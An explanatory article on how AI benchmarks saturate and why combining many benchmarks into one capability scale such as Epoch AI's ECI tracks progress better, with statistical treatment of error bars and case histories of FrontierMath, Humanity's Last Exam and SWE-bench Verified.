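# Why a single benchmark cannot track frontier AI progress over time, and how combining many benchmarks helps

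## What does a benchmark measure, and when is it saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters plot those scores against time to judge how fast AI is improving. These plots are limited because a benchmark's scores distinguish models only within a certain range of ability. Models below that range all score near the bottom, and models above it all score near the top. Successive frontier models, those at or near the best capability available when they came out, often cross the range within months or a couple of years. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

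### Items and scores

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Each item in the dataset is one question or task. In the simplest case, a model scores 1 for each item it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the average over all items.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a well-known benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In one mathematics question, the model has to choose how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, but the right answer is 76 because both ends of the list count. A model that picks 76 gets the point regardless of how it reached the answer.

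Other benchmarks require the model to produce its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Each item in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, is based on a real issue in an open-source Python project. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix. It then changes the code, and it passes only if the changed code passes every hidden test. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer earns 0.

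Accuracy measures how well a model did on a benchmark's items, but it is much less clear that it also measures the ability in the benchmark's name. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on two benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning, often agreed no better than rankings on benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on one well-known test of bias matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. A higher score is therefore better evidence that a model is more capable in general than that it is better at the labeled skill.

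### Why the usable range is narrower than 0% to 100%

MMLU's questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and scores near that level carry almost no information. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on MMLU. The three smaller models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. On HellaSwag, an easier test of common sense, the smaller models were already well above chance and improved more steadily with size, so they did differ in ability, but MMLU was too hard to show it. This is a floor effect, in which models of different capability all get close to the lowest possible score.

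A model can score below the floor set by random guessing. Epoch AI found three models that scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, because they got no points for answers that weren't in the required format. On benchmarks with open-ended answers, such as FrontierMath, guessing earns almost no points, so the floor is close to 0%.

The top of the range shrinks because benchmarks contain mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts them into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% were faulty. A model that knew everything but scored zero on the faulty items would get about 93.5% on MMLU, which is the benchmark's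 error ceiling.

Grading errors can greatly lower the highest score a model can get on a benchmark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the items that models seemed to get wrong on six physics benchmarks. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit. On CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, the published score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3%. After the physicists worked out their own reference answers and used a different grading procedure, the same model scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems, with their wording unchanged.

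Models can also pass flawed items, so a benchmark's errors don't set a firm ceiling on scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which it had evidently seen in training. Similarly, Gema and colleagues found that on MMLU's law and formal logic questions, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty items as on sound ones, which may mean that they had memorised the answers.

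Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. The best model still scored 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be possible if no broken task could be passed. Lenient tests are part of the explanation. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers thought the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

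Epoch AI corrects for floors and ceilings before it compares benchmarks. It converts a raw score s to (s − g)/(c − g), where g is the score from guessing and c is the highest attainable score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the main part of FrontierMath's first version at 43%, so c was 57% and, with g at 0, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. A new version, released in June 2026, repaired or removed the faulty problems. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of c, but for most benchmarks nobody has checked how many items are faulty. It also assumes that models earn no points on faulty items, and SWE-Bench Pro shows that this assumption is unsafe.

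### Saturation, human level and stagnation

A test has a ceiling effect, the opposite of a floor effect, when it is so easy that models of different capability all score near the top. When this happens to the best models of the day, the benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows in practice.

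GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, now meets both conditions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That one-point gap is about two questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models and cites saturation as the reason in *GPQA Diamond*.

A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach human level. Experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, but the benchmark kept distinguishing between models as scores rose another 30 points. How much room is left above the human score depends on the test. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues put expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, only a few points under the error ceiling, so a model that matches experts has little room left to improve. Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no natural top score. Epoch AI's *RIP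 Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends more tasks of this kind, because models can keep improving on them after passing the human baseline.

Sometimes the top models' scores on a benchmark are indistinguishable but well below its ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This matters for reading trends because a stagnated benchmark can become useful again when better models or methods arrive, whereas a saturated one can measure little further progress. Few benchmarks have a known ceiling, so stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice.

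The physics audit shows how misleading this can be. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large test written by subject experts. On its 202 text-only questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Such similar scores from rival companies' leading models could be mistaken for a limit on AI's ability in physics. On the 116 questions that remained after the audit, the same models scored 78.7% and 75.7%, so a good part of the apparent limit came from the benchmark.

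The corrected figures are probably slightly too high. For HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on in every attempt, so any flawed question it had been marked right on stayed in the benchmark. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is a better check because the physicists repaired questions where they could and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

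### The S-shaped curve

If a test is uninformative at both ends and informative in the middle, a plot of score against capability should be flat, then steep, then flat again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint work of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe this shape with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S:

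score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability. It is latent, meaning that researchers infer it from scores because they can't observe it directly. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. When the two are equal, the expected score is σ(0), or 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises around that point. It reflects how much the items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so the curve is steep. The formula comes from item response theory, the statistics used for educational tests in which different students get different questions.

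Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Capability here is measured in ECI points, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
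|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply, so the benchmark better distinguishes models near its difficulty level, but it also saturates sooner. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

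Raw scores make progress hard to judge because equal gains in capability stop producing equal gains in score. On the ARC-AGI curve, a model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 72%. At 155, 160 and 165, the expected scores are 88%, 96% and 98%. Progress would seem to slow almost to a stop if judged by scores alone, even though capability rose by five points each time.

Log-odds remove the bend. The odds of a score s are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For the logistic curve the odds work out as e^(α(C − D)), so taking the logarithm leaves

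ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D),

which is a straight line in C with slope α. In the same example the log-odds are about 1.0, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.1, and each step adds 5 × 0.21, or 1.05. At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, and close to those ends one lucky or unlucky item moves them a lot, so the straight line is least trustworthy where the benchmark is nearly used up.

An analyst first has to account for the benchmark's floor and ceiling. With a guessing score g and a ceiling c, the curve is score = g + (c − g)σ(α(C − D)), and the difficulty D corresponds to the midpoint between g and c instead of 50%. For MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling near 93.5%, the midpoint is about 59%. An analyst who overlooks the ceiling and takes log-odds of the raw scores will see the line flatten as models approach the ceiling, and may well attribute the flattening to the models instead of the benchmark.

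### Why forecasters want a measure that lasts for years

A forecaster needs a long record in the same units to predict where AI will be in three years or to tell whether progress is speeding up. Recent coding benchmarks show how hard that is to get. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave it up in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation after frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This leaves two short series with no common unit. The drop from 80.9% on the first test to 23.3% on the second is not a loss of ability, but the two scores don't show how much the tests differ in difficulty.

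A long record matters most for spotting a change of pace. Ho and colleagues want to be able to detect a sudden acceleration, which might follow if AI began to automate AI research. That requires a stretch of earlier progress for comparison and a measure whose trend changes only when the pace of progress does. Companies have a practical stake in this too. OpenAI tracks and forecasts coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, which informs its decisions about safety and deployment.

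Two candidates for a longer-lasting measure are the time horizon and the combined scale. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The combined scale comes from estimating the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks. It can place an old model and a new one on the same line even if no single test suits both. For example, GPT-2, from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

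## Why can a test that is too easy or too hard not tell models apart?

A benchmark score comes from a limited number of items, so it has a margin of error. When a forecaster converts the score into an estimate of capability, the estimate's margin of error depends on how high or low the score is. The same 200 items measure a model's capability about seven times more precisely at a score of 50% than at 99.5%.

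### From an error in the score to an error in capability

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from an endless supply of similar items. Another draw would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies from draw to draw. If a model gets a share s of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

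√(s(1−s)/n).

With 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% but only 1.0 point at 98%. A model that gets almost everything right will do so on nearly any sample of questions, so its score varies little.

To turn this into an error in capability, we need to know how fast the score rises as capability increases. The derivative of the logistic function σ(x) is σ(x)(1−σ(x)). On the curve score = σ(α(C − D)), one extra unit of capability therefore adds about

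α·s(1−s)

to the score. With a slope α of 1, that is 25 points per unit at a score of 50% and 2 points per unit at 98%.

Dividing the error in the score by this rate gives the error in capability:

error in C ≈ √(s(1−s)/n) / (α·s(1−s)) = 1/(α√(n·s(1−s))).

The table shows this for 200 items and a slope of 1. The last column gives the number of items a test would need at each score to be as precise as a 200-item test at a score of 50%.

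| Score | Error in the score | Points gained per unit of capability | Error in capability | Items needed for an error of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 25 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 9 | 0.24 | about 560 |
| 98% | 1.0 point | 2 | 0.51 | about 2,600 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 1.0 | about 10,000 |

Low scores mirror high ones, so the errors in capability at 10%, 2% and 0.5% are the same as at 90%, 98% and 99.5%.

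The error bar on the score is misleading because it is narrowest where the test is least useful. As the score rises from 50% to 99.5%, the error bar shrinks by a factor of seven, but the curve relating score to capability flattens by a factor of 50, so the error in estimated capability grows about sevenfold. Ho and colleagues use a capability scale on which WinoGrande has a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 is 0.14 units above o3 and 1.05 above the original GPT-4. For a 200-item test with a slope of 1, the capability error at 50% is about as large as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. At 99.5%, it is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

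By the same formula, a steep benchmark is more precise than a shallow one for models near its difficulty, but less precise for models far from it. Suppose that ARC-AGI and WeirdML, whose slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 per ECI point, each had 200 right-or-wrong items. For a model at their shared difficulty, the error would be 0.7 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.8 on WeirdML. For a model 20 points above that difficulty, the error would be 2.8 points on ARC-AGI and 2.4 on WeirdML.

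Item response theory (IRT) gives the same formula, starting from single items. An item's Fisher information measures how much one answer to it narrows the estimate of ability. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) defines it as the squared steepness of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. For the logistic curve, this equals α²·s(1−s), where s is now the chance of a right answer. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total (*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, 2026).

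Chang and Ying point out that an item's information becomes exponentially small when it is far too easy or too hard. With a slope of 1, an item whose difficulty is six units from a model's level gives about 1% as much information as a well-matched one.

### What the binomial approximation leaves out

The binomial formula √(s(1−s)/n) assumes that items are independent and marked either right or wrong, but many benchmarks have related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, so a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for related items, the standard error was three times as large on DROP and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics questions in many languages.

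Prompt wording and the choice of grader also affect scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Converting a score to capability also assumes that the benchmark's slope and difficulty are known, although analysts have to estimate both, and that the model has no special strengths that lift it above the curve on one subject. It also treats the curve as straight over the width of the error bar, which is inaccurate near the ends. For a model with 199 of 200 items right, one more mistake would lower the log-odds by 0.7, from 5.3 to 4.6, compared with only 0.02 in the middle of the range.

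When two models take the same test items, the choice of items affects both scores, so part of the error cancels when an analyst compares the models item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the error in the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the error in one model's score. If the two models' errors were independent, the error in the difference would be about 1.4 times as large as the error in one score.

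### Scores of zero and 100%

The usual error bar on a score s depends on s(1−s), so it has zero width when the score is exactly 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this clearly wrong, since a small test can easily produce such a score by chance. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rate.

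Suppose a model gets 0 of 50 items right. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^50, which equals 0.05 when p = 5.8%. Any higher rate would produce a zero less than 5% of the time, so 5.8% is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate. This bound places the model's capability at least 2.8/α below the benchmark's difficulty.

A score of zero sets no lower limit on a model's ability. On a 50-item test, a model with a true success rate of 1% would score zero about 61% of the time, and a model that could never solve any of the items would score zero every time, so we can't tell the two apart from a score of zero. Similarly, a score of 50 out of 50 puts the true rate above 94.2% but sets no upper limit on capability.

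More items only move the bound. If a model gets 0 of 200 right, the upper limit on its success rate falls from 5.8% to 1.5%, and the upper limit on its capability drops by another 1.4/α, but its capability still has no lower limit. A Bayesian analysis gives a finite lower limit, but that limit comes from the prior. The adaptive tests that Chang and Ying study avoid the problem by choosing each question according to the answers so far. They make the questions harder or easier until the test-taker has at least one right and one wrong answer, and only then estimate ability.

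The same problem arises when researchers estimate a benchmark's difficulty. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the benchmark is hard but give little idea of how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### What guessing costs

On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses add noise to the score. With a guessing floor g and no error ceiling, the chance of a right answer is P = g + (1−g)σ(α(C − D)), which IRT calls the three-parameter model. Its information formula, as given in *From evaluation to learning* (2013), a paper on computerized teaching and testing, is

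α² · (1−P)/P · (P−g)²/(1−g)².

On a four-option test, where g is 25%, each item carries 0.0104α² of information about a model that scores 30%. Without guessing, the same model would get (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or 6.7%, of the items right, and each item would carry 0.067 × 0.933 × α², or 0.062α². Guessing therefore cuts the information to a sixth. For this model, 200 four-option questions give about as much information as 33 questions that nobody could guess, and the error in the capability estimate is about 2.4 times as large as it would be without guessing.

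Dividing one formula by the other gives (P−g)/P, the share of the score that exceeds chance. For the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which scored 26.0% on MMLU, that share is under 4%. The loss shrinks as scores rise, but it never falls below a quarter. Guessing also changes which difficulty is most informative. By Chang and Ying's formula, a four-option item is most informative about a model with a 68% chance of getting it right, compared with 50% for an item without guessing.

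Faulty items cause a similar loss at the top of the score range because they limit how high a model can score. If 6.5% of items are faulty, as on MMLU, and no model can pass them, the highest attainable score is 93.5%. If nobody knows which items are faulty, each item gives about a seventh as much information about a model that scores 90% as it would at the same score on a test without errors.

### Three mathematics tests, 2023 to 2025

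Epoch AI has published a table of models' scores on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has practice problems for a high-school competition, and FrontierMath has much harder problems. A dash means the table has no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 119.9 | – | 3% | – |
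| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | – | 6% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | 134.3 | – | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high (August 2025) | 144.1 | – | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-5, high (August 2025) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

"High" refers to the amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers.

GPT-4 scores near the maximum on GSM8K, while OTIS is far too hard for it. On OTIS, GPT-4 scores two points below Claude 2, although it is almost six points ahead on the ECI. On a test of 50 problems, two points would be a single problem. Both models are among the 14 in the table with an ECI between 115 and 126. All 14 score between 1% and 4% on OTIS, with little sign that the stronger ones do better. Scores also bunch together near the top of GSM8K, where five models spread over nine ECI points all score between 89% and 92%.

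On OTIS, which better suits their level, GPT-4o scores 6% and Mistral Medium 3 scores 32%. Both round to 0% on FrontierMath, which is too hard to show this difference. The ECI is not a fully independent check on such comparisons, because it includes these three benchmarks, but they are only three of its 39.

The two GPT-5 models are four points apart on OTIS and seven points apart on FrontierMath. The wider gap doesn't prove much by itself, because in log-odds the two gaps are nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.39. How well each test separates the models depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, according to Bowyer and colleagues. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the seven-point gap is about 2.0 standard errors. On an OTIS test of the same length, the four-point gap would be about 1.6 standard errors. OTIS was therefore becoming a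 weaker test for these models but could still help tell them apart.

GPT-5 at its lower "medium" setting and GPT-5 mini at "high" both score 87% on OTIS, but on FrontierMath GPT-5 scores 25% and GPT-5 mini scores 20%.

### A benchmark as a sensor with a limited range

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a sensor that responds only within a certain range. They treat each score as a measurement of capability with an implicit error bar, whose length depends on where the model lies in that range. To estimate the error bar, they fit Epoch AI's curves to real scores, measure how widely the scores scatter around each curve, and divide the scatter by the curve's steepness. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, they calculate that a score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4.

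Their scatter includes chance, differences in how evaluators ran the test, and special strengths of particular models. The binomial formula ignores the last two. But they assume that scores scatter equally widely at every level, and they warn that this fits poorly near the top and bottom of the scale, where real scores vary less than in the middle.

If the scatter in scores is constant, the error in estimated capability grows 5.3-fold, from 0.75 at a score of 50% to about 4 at 95%. If the scatter instead shrank near 0% and 100%, as binomial error does, the error would grow 2.3-fold, to about 1.7. In both cases the benchmark becomes less precise as models approach its ceiling, but how quickly is uncertain.

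Ihle and Bynke point out that benchmark designers trade range for precision when they make questions equally hard instead of varying their difficulty. IRT quantifies this trade-off. Without guessing, the information from one item, summed over the whole capability scale, equals the item's slope. Changing the item's difficulty moves that information to another part of the scale but doesn't increase it.

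Epoch AI gives a model a separate ECI for a field such as mathematics only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, after correction for floors and ceilings. By the binomial formula, the error in a model's estimated ability at those limits is 2.3 times the error at 50%.

### How far more items or repeated runs help

Adding items improves a test's precision slowly, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of items. A test on which a model scores 98% would need nearly 13 times as many items to match the precision of a test on which it scores 50%. If the new items are faulty as often as the old ones, part of this effort goes into measuring the benchmark's share of faulty questions more precisely.

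Running a model several times on the same questions is often cheaper than writing new ones, but it reduces only the error that comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. The error that comes from the choice of questions remains. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance with only one run per question.

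Wang found that real benchmarks tend to have more questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Under the distribution Wang fitted, repeated runs can remove at most half of the variance in a single model's score, so they reduce the error in its estimated capability by no more than about 30%. Near a benchmark's ceiling, this improvement is small compared with the precision already lost.

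Comparing models item by item can detect smaller differences than comparing their overall scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. An item-by-item comparison lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. When both models score near 100%, though, few items can separate them. If each misses 4 of 200 questions, they can disagree on at most 8, so at least 192 questions give no evidence about which model is better.

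Choosing items that match the model's ability can achieve more than adding items at random. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and slope of every item in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during training, always picking the item that was most informative at the model's current estimated ability. On MMLU, this method used fifty times fewer items than random selection, yet gave steadier results and better predicted how the models would rank on a related benchmark. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end.

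A benchmark can therefore measure much less than its number of items suggests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on three safety benchmarks, a small number of items supply most of the information about a typical model. Adaptive selection makes good use of those items, but it can't add hard items that a benchmark lacks.

Some developers respond with small sets of very hard problems, on the view that a model can't solve them by luck. Wang accepts that a single success on an important open problem would be strong evidence of ability. But when success is that unlikely, the model usually fails, and a failure everyone expected provides almost no information. Once models start to solve some of the problems, a small test is as noisy as any other test of its size. Wang suggests learning more from each attempt than whether the model passed, as interviewers do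 when they look at how a candidate reached an answer.

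## How fast do benchmarks saturate, and what drives it?

Few benchmarks for frontier models stay useful for more than two years. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says that most benchmarks last months and really good ones last a year or two. According to Akhtar and colleagues, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reported that saturation was already common, and that scores on popular benchmarks often rose quickly after release and then levelled off. Ott and colleagues did not set a numerical test for saturation or analyse its causes, but Akhtar and colleagues tried to do both.

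### Three case histories

Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, put the best score at launch at about 5%, or two or three problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems then in use.

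Most of the rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores came late. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025 and 19% for the later Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's table from September lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%.

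These scores aren't directly comparable because the test changed along the way. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could pass any of those 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the first version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% means it solved about 61% of the sound problems. Part of the jump from 38% to 83.0% therefore probably came from fixing the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the fixes raised scores across FrontierMath and left the ranking of models much the same.

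Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced in January 2025 in a paper of the same name, has lasted longer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, and the exam's makers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. On February 12, 2026, the record was still below that, at 48.4%. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a later score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's table from September 2026 lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

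The 65.0% is for a model with tools, whereas the exam's official leaderboard focuses on models without them, so some of the rise from 8.3% to 65.0% may come from the tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people also confuse scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. The audit of HLE's physics part showed that faulty questions can lower scores substantially, so the exam as a whole may be closer to its ceiling than 65% suggests.

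SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months before OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI cited flawed tests and leaked solutions. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one. Training on the original fix exposes a model to the details these tests require, which gives it an advantage over other models on the flawed tasks.

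To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks, giving it 15 turns to try different approaches. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. These examples show that solutions leaked, but not how much the leaks raised any model's score.

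Scores also depend on the testing setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same models scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its test environments, limits on text, and scaffold (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files) in February 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, but OpenAI's audit found flaws in at least 16%, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

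Scores on some benchmarks rise from near the bottom of the range to near the top with a single new model. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments, where its predecessor scored 7.8%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which it says did not specifically target the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, is the only model in OpenAI's table with a score in between.

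Benchmark designers have trouble predicting how fast their benchmarks will saturate. Models took longer to reach 50% on HLE than its makers thought plausible. Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that, when GPT-5.4 Pro held the record, FrontierMath's team expected saturation in "the next year or two", but Tier 4 was nearly saturated well within a year. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it came out.

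### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They found only two more candidates in a search of 186 highly cited papers. They then added some benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones, which brought the total to 60. These benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, format and known faults, and a second person reviewed every entry.

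To measure saturation, they compare the best model's score s₁ with the fifth-best model's score s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reach at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach at least 0.9.

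They also tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than ones with private test sets | No clear difference, but only 4 benchmarks are private |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | English-only ones are more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Human-written benchmarks last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Expert-written ones are less saturated than others of similar age; synthetic ones are too new to judge |
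| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No clear difference between 28 closed and 31 open-ended benchmarks |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | A weak link with age, and none with citations once age is accounted for |
| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Age alone is a weak predictor of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% are highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend is not statistically significant. But in a regression that includes all the properties, age and the number of test items are the most consistent predictors, and larger tests are less saturated.

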